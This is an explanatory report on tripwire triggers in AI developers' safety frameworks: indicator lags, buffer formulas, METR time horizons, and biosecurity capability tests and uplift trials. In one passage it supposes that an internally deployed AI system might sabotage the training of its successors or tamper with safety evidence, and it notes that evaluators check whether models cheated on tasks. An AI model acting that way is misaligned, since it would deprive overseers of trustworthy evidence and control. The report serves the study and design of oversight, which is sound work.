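# Lagging indicators as tripwires in conditional AI safety commitments

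## What conditional safety commitments are and what makes an indicator lag

A conditional safety commitment is a promise or rule that a stated safeguard will follow once a stated condition holds. AI developers have made such promises since 2023 about the possible dangers of their most capable models, and lawmakers have since built on them. If the condition is met only after the damage is done, a company can keep its promise without protecting anyone from that damage.

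The usual example is a model that can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, works through it at length. The general form is: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development if that is what it takes. (Holden Karnofsky helped to develop the idea and later led the 2026 rewriting of the policy at Anthropic, an AI developer whose president is Karnofsky's spouse.)

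The danger in this example is that a chatbot gives would-be attackers the expert advice most of them lack. Few people know how to build a biological weapon, and very few of those want to. A model that advises anyone who asks increases the number of people with both the knowledge and the intent.

The trigger is a description of what the model can do, which Karnofsky calls a "tripwire capability." By his rough numbers, a model has this capability if its advice would give a college-educated person with no relevant expertise a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon with perhaps $50,000 and six months.

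The indicator is what the developer measures, and here it cannot be the trigger itself. Testing for the trigger directly would mean recruiting novices, giving some of them the model and seeing who manages to release a weapon, which nobody is going to do. A developer can instead set volunteers laboratory work of similar difficulty on a harmless pathogen, which is slow and expensive, or give the model exam questions about biology, which is quick and cheap. When Karnofsky wrote, most developers did something like the latter. Exam questions are much easier than the real task, so a model that fails them probably cannot do the task, but passing is only weak evidence that it can. Because these rule-out tests cannot show exactly where the tripwire lies, a developer can leave a buffer by acting when the results suggest that the capability is near.

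The response in Karnofsky's example is to deploy the model only where a determined attacker would reliably fail to get the advice out of it, and to store its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) only where terrorists are very unlikely to steal them. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy or even keep such a model. In practice that probably means pausing development at the first signs that the tripwire is close. Strong security and restrictions that users cannot bypass with prompts take a long time to build, so the trigger has to come early enough to leave time to build them.

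Finally, somebody has to declare that the condition holds. Under a voluntary policy, the developer makes that declaration and also bears the cost of the response. Karnofsky thought the scheme would need outside auditors and regulation in the long run.

It is worth keeping the trigger and the indicator apart. A company can choose a sensible trigger and then measure it badly.

### Where the form came from and who uses it

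Anthropic published the first policy of this kind on 19 September 2023. Its most notable part, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, was a commitment to pause scaling or delay new models whenever their abilities outpaced the company's safety procedures. A week later METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, set out the general idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR wrote that a good policy needs limits on dangerous capability, protections to match, evaluations that catch early warning signs, a readiness to pause, and a way for outsiders to check all this.

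Part of the appeal was political. People who expected dangerous models within a year or two and people who expected none for decades could sign the same document, because it committed them to respond whenever such models appeared. The sceptics could expect to do little more than some testing.

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable, and to monitor how close their models came to them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risk below the thresholds. Four more companies joined later. As of December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve published policies, usually called frontier safety frameworks. Only nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, which are the "if" in a conditional commitment, and eight stated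 conditions for halting development.

Where a framework has thresholds, crossing one does not necessarily stop a release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the industry's own body, describes developers first asking whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm. If it does, they then ask whether their safeguards reduce the risk enough to go ahead. The timing problem mostly affects the first question, since a late answer delays everything that follows.

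Some elements of conditional commitments are now required by law. California's Senate Bill 53, which Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) dates to January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and describe the thresholds they use to recognise a catastrophic capability. The passage that METR quotes refers to thresholds "used by" the developer, so the company chooses the level. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks more of its signatories, who must define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do. At least one tier must be above what the model has reached, so the company has to write down a trigger in advance. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frameworks and incident reporting, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes, and both take effect in 2027. More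 recently, conditional commitments have appeared in economic policy proposals that tie help for workers to the unemployment rate.

The voluntary promises have become weaker in one respect. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, arguing that stopping alone would only let less careful rivals take the lead (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). On 30 November it still paused the general release of new advanced models to let safety and security measures keep up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

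### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator changes before the harm it is meant to track, while a lagging indicator changes only once the harm has begun or ended. Economists use these terms for the business cycle. For example, permits to build houses rise before construction does, and unemployment often keeps rising after a recession has ended.

Whether an indicator is leading or lagging depends on the harm in question, so the same measurement can be early for one harm and late for another. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March, lets its own staff use it from April, runs its biology tests in May and releases it to the public in June. (The dates are invented, but the order is not unusual.) The May score is a leading indicator for an attack by a member of the public. The attacker cannot start before June, and Karnofsky's novice then needs about six months, so the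 developer has perhaps seven months' warning.

Misuse by an employee becomes possible in April, so a score that arrives in May could come a month too late. Theft of the weights is possible as soon as there are weights worth stealing, so the same test lags that harm by two months or more.

METR's 2023 page already covered risks that arise before public release. In its bioweapon example, safeguards had to hold against both internal and external users, and a developer that could not ensure this was not to deploy the model, even internally. Security against theft had to be in place before it was safe to build the model at all. A developer that waits until just before public release to test can meet these conditions only by luck or by forecasting what the next model will be able to do.

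Internal use has come to matter more since then. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concerns AI systems that could carry out sabotage, and Anthropic expects it to apply in the near term mainly to systems used heavily within AI companies. Such a system might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence people use to judge its safety. A test just before release is nearly worthless as a warning of that harm. The test should instead come before internal deployment, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on a review at that stage.

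Whether a lag is tolerable depends on how much of the harm occurs before the response takes effect, and whether anyone can undo it. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, gives the example of a model that is very good at fraud. The first incidents would push banks to spend more on detection, possibly using the same sort of AI, and most of the potential damage might never happen. A lagging indicator is adequate in this case because the early losses are small and the defence is quick. Frontier frameworks mostly address different risks, which the Frontier Model Forum describes as potentially instantaneous or irreversible, typically without adequate warning signs beforehand.

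Karnofsky similarly concedes that, while commitments made in advance suit dangers that people can prevent, it may be better to notice and react when harm builds up through many small incidents.

### Three kinds of trigger

Developers' frameworks use capability tests as triggers. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards before it deploys the model. The main advantage of this kind of trigger is that it can fire before anyone has tried to cause harm. But a test result is evidence about an ability in a controlled setting, and people must still judge whether that ability would lead to an attack.

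Incident reports are made after something has happened. New York's RAISE Act will require developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), two of the critical safety incidents are loss of control of a model and theft of its weights, if either results in death or bodily injury. A report of either comes too late to protect the people harmed, but if the incident is small, the report could still be an early sign of a larger one.

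Social statistics measure the state of a whole population. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed an economic framework for the United States that uses the unemployment rate as its primary trigger. The framework sets tiers of policy at about 5 percent, about 10 percent and an unprecedented level above that. The latest rate at the time was 4.3 percent (Fortune, 2026). Official statisticians publish the rate regularly, and most people know roughly what it means. But it rises only once people are already out of work, and a rise to 10 percent would not by itself show that AI was the cause.

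The three indicators differ in where they sit on the path from a model to a harm. For a high test score to lead to a catastrophe, somebody has to want to cause one, get past the safeguards and carry out the plan. Any of these steps may fail, so a high score is weak evidence that harm will follow. An injury or a lost job requires no such inference, because the steps leading to it have already happened. Choosing an indicator later on the path therefore gives more certainty but leaves less time to respond.

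### Early evidence is uncertain and certain evidence is late

Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and one way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress that plausibly owes a good deal to automation. In Anthropic's illustration, a normal year brings a 9-fold gain in "effective scale", which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, so a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain. If a company waited to observe a full year at that rate, its safeguards would come due only when it already had nine times the effective scale that normal progress would have given it. Acting on expectation avoids the wait but relies on a forecast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 2026 filing in which Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future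 models, not what it had observed in current ones.

In February, explaining the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" about the risk from biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.

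Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, as a precaution. This protects against a miss, where the danger arrives but the trigger has not fired, at the risk of a false alarm. Besides the burden of the safeguards themselves, the company found another drawback, which was that its own doubts made a weak case for asking other developers and governments to act too. In 2023, METR had worried that nobody might manage to build measures that reliably catch early warnings without constant false alarms, and so far that worry looks justified.

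Governments face the same choice with less information. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A tripwire does not remove this dilemma, because whoever sets it must still decide in advance how much doubt to accept in exchange for earlier warning. Deciding that sensibly requires some idea of how long each step takes, from the first dangerous use to a working safeguard.

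## Working out how late a trigger will fire

If a trigger is set exactly at the level where harm begins, its safeguard will arrive late, because people need time to notice the crossing, agree that it happened and respond. The total delay, L, runs from when the danger becomes real to when the response takes effect. Estimating L means listing the steps in between, estimating how many months each will take and adding them up.

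### Adding up the delays

| Step | What happens | Months (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Testers wait for the next scheduled test, then run it | 2 |
| Smoothing | Analysts average several readings to reduce noise | 1.5 |
| Publication | The measuring body checks and releases the result | 0.5 |
| Confirmation | Someone repeats the test or reviews it from outside | 1 |
| Decision | Those in charge declare that the condition holds | 1 |
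| Building | Engineers or officials put the safeguard in place | 3 |
| Total (L) | | 9 |

The months in the table are invented. A real list will probably contain some zeros, because a single capability test, for example, needs no averaging. When two steps run at the same time, only the longer one counts toward the total, as when engineers start on the safeguard while reviewers are still checking the result.

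The measurement delay includes the wait for the next test as well as the time the test takes. The danger may arise the day after a test, so a cautious planner counts the whole interval between tests. A quantity that doubles every four months can grow eightfold between yearly tests. In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s.

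METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that the evaluation itself takes at least one to two weeks. Staff have to get the model working with its tools, launch about a thousand runs, restart those that break, and check by hand whether the model cheated. The results can be published much later or, for some models, never. After its May 2026 update, the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among recent models without a measurement. A trigger tied to METR's published figures could not have fired at all for these models.

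Smoothing a series also delays the trigger. Suppose a series rises by one point a week and the trigger uses the average of the last 13 weekly values. When the latest value is 112, the average of 100 to 112 is 106, which was the value six weeks earlier. In general, the average of the last n readings of a steadily rising series lags by (n − 1)/2 readings. If the series grows by a constant percentage, the lag is slightly shorter. After a sudden jump to a new level, the average takes seven weeks to get halfway to that level and 13 to reach it.

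The averaging that causes this six-week delay also makes the number steadier. If the weekly errors are independent, averaging 13 readings cuts the random error by a factor of about 3.6. That may justify the delay for a noisy statistic such as weekly benefit claims, and some US unemployment benefit triggers do use 13-week averages. Such a long average is a poor choice when the danger grows quickly.

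Confirmation can take longer than the original test. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a high-access investigation into how much AI was speeding up research at the company. The investigation took a few months, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the investigation, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

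This kind of dispute can also delay the decision. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, can block coordinated action, as it has in climate negotiations. Planners should therefore allow extra months for confirmation and decision, because these can't be scheduled as reliably as a test.

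### Turning the delay into a buffer

For the safeguard to be ready on time, the trigger has to sit at the level that the measured quantity reaches L months before it becomes dangerous. A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) in L months. If it is at level T when the clock starts, it will be at T × 2^(L/d) when the safeguard is ready. That final level should be no higher than H, the level at which harm begins, so the highest safe trigger is:

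T = H × 2^(−L/d)

With L = 9 months, the trigger must sit at about 41 percent of H if d = 7 months, and at about 21 percent if d = 4 months. In the second case, there is no time to spare once a model reaches about a fifth of the dangerous level.

Each month of delay lowers the trigger by about 9 percent when d is 7, and by about 16 percent when d is 4, so the developer can calculate the effect of each step. Removing the month and a half of smoothing listed in the table would raise the trigger from 21 to 27 percent of H when d is 4, and the developer could wait longer before acting and still be on time.

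The formula applies only to quantities that grow by doubling. For a statistic that rises by a fixed amount each month, the buffer is that amount multiplied by L. An unemployment rate rising by 0.2 points a month rises 1.8 points in nine months.

### What METR's trend implies

The best-known AI measure with a published doubling time is METR's "time horizon". METR estimates how long a skilled person takes on each of a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI model, and fits a curve of the model's success against task length. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 percent success rate. A two-hour horizon therefore means that the model has even odds of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, not that it can work alone for two hours.

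In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The doubling time depends heavily on where the fit begins, as the table shows for L = 9 months. For the last column, we assume that harm begins at H = 80 hours, or about two working weeks, because Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments revise their plans once AI systems can complete multiweek software projects on their own.

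| Start of the fit | Doubling time | Trigger as a share of H | Trigger if H is 80 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 38 percent | 30 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 23 percent | 19 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 12 percent | 9 hours |

The two values of d in the earlier example thus roughly match the long-run trend and the trend since 2023. METR gives a range of 107 to 161 days for the 2023 figure, which would put the trigger between 17 and 31 percent of H. It gives no range for the 2024 figure.

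There is good reason to plan on the faster trends. In January, Ajeya Cotra forecast a leading horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, already somewhat above what the long-run trend implied. By early March, she thought the forecast was far too conservative, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had come out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five. Because new models arrive in jumps, the frontier can pass a trigger months before a smooth curve would have reached it.

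Part of the recent speed may come from how METR measures it, though. Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Leading models moved through this range after 2023, so the doubling times fitted to those years may be somewhat too short for the longer tasks that matter now.

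Uncertainty about the level of the time horizon is a bigger problem than uncertainty about its growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every case, but a systematic error in the completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 131 days, that shift equals about five months of growth, which is longer than any single step in the table of delays.

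The uncertainty is larger still for the strongest models. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes all three triggers in the last column. At 131 days per doubling, growth from the bottom of that interval to the top would take about sixteen months. Someone using this kind of trigger could not have told whether it should already have fired or should fire a year later.

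The cause is a shortage of long tasks. METR had only 31 that take a person eight hours or more, and had timed people on five of them. Since May, METR has warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, which rules out two of the three triggers. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Anyone who derives a trigger from the formula should check that the test can still give a usable reading at that level.

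### How developers have built in buffers

A developer knows roughly how much computing power a training run will use before the run begins, so a trigger based on computing power has almost no measurement delay. But computing power is an imperfect guide to danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that better algorithms can make a small model dangerous, while many large models are harmless. The Forum recommends using such thresholds at most as a first filter for deciding which models to examine.

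Anthropic similarly used computing power to space out its tests and to define a buffer. Its September 2023 policy called for tests every three months and a sixfold "scaling buffer". A test was meant to give warning while reaching the dangerous level would still take about six times as much effective compute (much the same as the "effective scale" described earlier).

How long a sixfold buffer lasts depends on the pace of progress. At a ninefold gain a year, the normal pace in Anthropic's illustration, a sixfold gain takes almost ten months, just enough to cover an L of nine months. If progress is twice as fast, it takes less than five. A developer that never revises its buffer will get less and less warning as AI speeds up AI research.

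Anthropic also had trouble showing that the buffer existed. In October 2024, it reported that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin. Its methods could not predict one with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities were rising smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

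The same review found that the latest round of tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic responded by lengthening the interval to six months, so that staff would not have to rush to draw out a model's best performance. Rushed tests can miss dangerous abilities, but a longer interval also requires a larger buffer, because a quantity that doubles every four months grows 1.7-fold in three months and 2.8-fold in six. Anthropic conceded at the same time that it could not measure its existing buffer.

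Under the 2024 policy, a full assessment fell due after six months or after a more than fourfold increase in effective compute. Combining the two conditions was sensible because either could be met first. At a ninefold gain a year, a fourfold increase takes seven to eight months, so the six-month limit comes first. If the pace doubles, the increase takes less than four months, and the compute condition brings the test forward. However, Anthropic would look for either condition only during a preliminary check, which it would carry out "routinely". *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on LessWrong, called that word vague and asked for a full assessment at least every six months. A commenter replied that the policy already required one. Two attentive readers thus disagreed about the longest possible gap between tests, so nobody can calculate L with confidence.

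In February 2026, Anthropic moved to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Williams and Freund describe these reports as covering its public models and any internal ones that it thinks could add significant risk. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a threshold has been passed. For automated AI research, it suggests that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with lighter safeguards may be sensible. These would act as a buffer, but Anthropic has only raised the possibility.

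Google DeepMind's framework, as Karnofsky quoted it in 2024, relied on early warning evaluations. If a model reached the warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would either put further development or deployment on hold or adopt additional protocols, such as more precise tests. A hold on development stops the developer's own models from improving, so the months spent building the safeguard drop out of L, whereas they still count if the company only runs more precise tests. In the example above, a hold cuts L from nine months to six and raises the permissible trigger from 21 to 35 percent of H when d is 4.

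A developer that has given up its commitment to pause, as Anthropic has, therefore needs an earlier trigger than one that has kept it, though neither can make its rivals pause. Such a developer can recover some of the time with temporary measures. In 2024, Anthropic promised to act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels if it could not put the required safeguards in place immediately. The developer can also start building safeguards early. Karnofsky describes a company that forecasts when its models will reach the tripwire and staffs its security teams to be ready by then, so that most of the work is done before the trigger fires.

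### When a late trigger is good enough

Some harms do not need a buffer. Sarma and colleagues recommend that safety and security measures follow what AI systems can do, while policies for workers can respond to effects already visible in the labour market, such as lost jobs. Whether this division works depends on how reversible the harm is and how long the response takes to build.

When the harm is a single irreversible event, the key figure is the chance that it happens before the response is ready. A catastrophe with a 1 percent chance each month has a nearly 9 percent chance of happening within nine months, and no safeguard can undo it afterwards. Stolen model weights are similar, since the owner cannot get every copy back. Strong security is also slow to build, so the argument for acting on capability is decisive for these dangers, even if doing so causes some false alarms.

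When harm builds up gradually, a planner can estimate how much accumulates during the delay. Over nine months, harm at a constant rate adds up to nine times the monthly amount, but if the rate doubles every four months, the total is about 22 times the starting monthly rate. A late trigger is tolerable if later payments or repairs can make up for most of that harm.

Lost wages meet this condition fairly well, since a government can pay them in arrears. There is also a strong case against tying help for workers to benchmark scores. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside two AI companies. At 80 percent success, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If task lengths double every 131 days, a 33-fold gap is nearly two years of progress.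 Naam also finds that the gap is widening, so a benchmark trigger for unemployment support could fire years before many people lost their jobs.

Some labour policies take effect faster than others. Income support can follow observed effects if a benefit system already exists, because that system can raise its payments soon after the trigger fires. Retraining needs an earlier signal, because a programme that still needs a law, a budget and teachers may take longer than all the other steps together, and by then some workers will have lost homes that back pay cannot restore.

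A lagging trigger can be reasonable even in security. Anthropic's planned safeguards in 2024 included a system for detecting successful jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) after the fact and patching them quickly. This is reasonable where a single jailbreak gives an attacker only part of what a weapon requires, but it would be inadequate if one long conversation could provide everything.

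In both fields, a late trigger is useful only if somebody has already prepared the response. In a small pilot, Mengesha and colleagues judged whether governments could use various crisis powers in time under different AI scenarios. In the vast majority of cases, they thought governments could do so only with prior preparation. Existing institutions seemed better placed to handle biological and cyber emergencies than loss of control over an AI system. These findings are tentative because the team covered only 13 of 65 powers and did the rating itself. Governments can also prepare for the wrong emergency. Influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the resulting plans did not allow for the symptomless spread of COVID-19.

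## Capability tests as triggers

Developers test for dangerous abilities using methods that range from multiple-choice exams to weeks of laboratory work by volunteers. The table lists the main kinds of test, from the quickest to the most informative, with the rough time each takes. Passing is the worrying result, because it means the model succeeded at the task.

| Test | Time to a result | If the model fails | If the model passes |
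|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Days or less | It probably lacks the dangerous ability | It has knowledge that people may or may not be able to use |
| Automated task | Days to weeks | It probably cannot do that step alone | It can do one step that needs only a computer |
| Expert red-teaming | Weeks | These experts got no serious help | At least some experts can get serious help |
| Controlled trial | Days for a written plan, months for laboratory work | It gave these people no large advantage | It helps people like these with work like this |
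| Limit eval | Up to a year or so | It probably falls short of the tripwire | It may well have reached the tripwire |

### How a rule-out test works and why it wears out

A rule-out test, such as a biology exam, is useful only if nearly every dangerous model passes it and plenty of harmless ones fail.

As an invented example, suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and that 99 percent of models with the ability would pass a test for it. If only 20 percent of harmless models pass, a fail lowers the chance of danger to about 0.1 percent, and a pass raises it to 35 percent. Now suppose models improve until 95 percent of harmless ones pass. A pass then raises the chance only to 10.4 percent. The test still detects dangerous models as well as before, but most harmless models now pass too, so the developer learns almost nothing from a pass.

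In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). Until then, companies could cite models doing worse than experts as a reason to think biological risk was low. SecureBio, a group that builds biosecurity tests, has since assessed a pre-release model that beat every expert's score on its question sets.

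In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each model. They found that many questions no longer distinguished between models, but a harder group still did, and recent gains were concentrated in difficult questions thought to matter for real risks. A developer can therefore drop the easy questions and keep using the hard ones for a while.

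The content of the questions also matters. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* compares three question sets that developers use and rates the Virology Capabilities Test well above LAB-Bench, which covers general research skills, and WMDP, which covers hazardous facts. One reason is that the virology test targets tacit knowledge, the know-how that people usually pick up in the lab. A model that fails a test of textbook facts is clearly far from dangerous, but one that passes may still be unable to help someone with a practical problem such as cells that keep dying.

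Question sets are expensive to build, though they cost little to reuse. METR estimates that the virology test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. Models seem to beat most such sets within months, so a developer that relies on them has to keep paying for new ones.

### Automated tasks and expert red-teaming

In an automated task, the model does a piece of work instead of answering questions about it. SecureBio has a set of biosecurity tasks that need only a computer, and a longer exercise in which the model designs a protein using specialised biological AI tools. The pre-release model that beat the experts on questions also did well on these tasks, but no better than other leading models, and SecureBio called these results less conclusive.

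A pass shows that the model can use its knowledge, which an exam can't show, but not whether a novice could do the physical steps that follow. A fail is reassuring only if the model had the right tools. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that general models and biological tools may together create greater risks than either poses alone. If an attacker could connect the two, testing the general model by itself doesn't measure the combined risk. Such tests also take longer than an exam, judging by the one to two weeks per model that METR takes for software tasks.

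Some abilities, such as devising a new weapon, can't be measured by a multiple-choice test with an answer key. Developers instead use expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and judge what they receive. Much of Anthropic's case that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not crossed one of its higher thresholds came from such exercises. The threshold concerns whether a model could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team needs to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon.

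*Review of the CB risk determination*, a post on LessWrong, objects that these exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three covering chemical weapons. That is very few for ruling anything out. If a model would seriously help half of all such experts, there is still a one in eight chance that it would seriously help none of three picked at random. Three experts who read many answers closely learn more than this calculation suggests, but they cannot represent every kind of specialist.

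A small panel is better at detecting danger than at ruling it out, because the trigger fires if even one expert comes away with a workable new design. The panel mainly requires time from people who are hard to find. METR notes that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, and that success is harder to define when the work is new.

### Trials with and without the model

The tripwire in Karnofsky's example concerns what a person can do with a model's help, so the natural test is to give some people the model and others only the internet, then compare their results. Researchers call the difference "uplift".

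In the quickest version of such a trial, participants only write a plan. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one that Anthropic ran with groups of eight to ten people, who had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the uplift as 2.53-fold for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for Claude Sonnet 4. With groups this small, one unusually able participant can change the ratio considerably, and the trial doesn't test whether participants could carry out their plans.

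The same paper's table of past trials shows how much the results depend on the model and the task. In 2024, OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students found at most mild uplift. By 2026, novices using models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4 were 4.16 times as accurate on biology tasks done at a computer.

That last figure comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which had 57 participants. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, worked through written and multiple-choice tasks over two months. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and usually did one longer coding task each. Many of the questions came from existing sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench. A novice can do well on those by copying the model's answers. The study therefore shows that novices can get correct answers from a model, but not that they could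 use those answers in a laboratory.

### The 2025 laboratory trial

Anthropic has not named the laboratory trial it supported. It is probably the one that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which is dated six days before Anthropic's February post. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund that trial, and staff from several developers, including Anthropic, helped with the design, according to the paper.

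Active Site, a nonprofit, recruited 153 people around Boston with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They used harmless materials to work on five tasks that together modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

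The participants were given goals but no protocols or instruction, and had to pick the right supplies from a list that also included irrelevant ones. The models' safety classifiers were turned off so that refusals would not hide what information the models could provide. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group did (5.2 percent), against five in the internet group (6.6 percent). Other results showed some smaller signs of benefit. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 percent in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. A greater share of the AI group also completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored. Pooling the tasks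 after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated a 1.4-fold benefit on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

This is decent evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence against a modest one, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. At the rates they saw, a model that doubled the odds of finishing, raising the share of people who finished from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent, would have produced a statistically significant result only 36 percent of the time.

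The trial also differs from an attack in that participants had easier work but less time. They had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. The 39 sessions come to 156 hours, while someone working full time for the six months in Karnofsky's example would have about a thousand.

Experts had expected more help from the models. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including virologists, biosecurity experts and forecasters with good track records. Their median forecast of the AI group's success rate was 27 percent. After they learned the true figure, their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They had also estimated in advance what that chance would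 be if a later trial found success rates of 25 percent with AI and 5 percent without, and the median was 0.7 percent. The largest trial of its kind thus changed the estimated risk only a little, and even a strongly positive result would have roughly doubled it.

### How the trial's result went out of date

Participants could use new models as they appeared. GPT-5 became available on 7 August, in time for the last 12 of the 39 sessions, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, in time for the last five. METR counts four frontier models launched during the trial. The paper is dated 18 February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session, and its reference list includes the documentation for Claude Opus 4.6.

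Preparation took even longer than the trial. It needed four people's full attention for more than a year, according to a METR post whose author helped run the study. The study cost $1.9 million, less than LAB-Bench, so skilled staff and time were in shorter supply than money.

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) gives a more specific reason to doubt that the result still holds. It is based on a rereading of the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the DNA assembly task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but only 12 of them finished the task, which seemed to show that hands-on skill was the obstacle.

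However, many of the 56 ordered several DNA fragments, only some of which were correct, and then used the wrong ones. Others chose the wrong method. Only 29 people made choices that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 percent) succeeded. The success rate with perfect advice is unknown, because some of those who chose wrongly might have failed at the lab work anyway. But mid-2025 models gave a lot of bad advice on a step that needs no laboratory skill, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

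The models' own errors caused many of the failures, so a developer cannot use the result to show that a 2026 model falls below the trigger. Only a new trial could show how much the corrected advice helps. The result might have held for several generations of models if poor manual skill had caused the failures.

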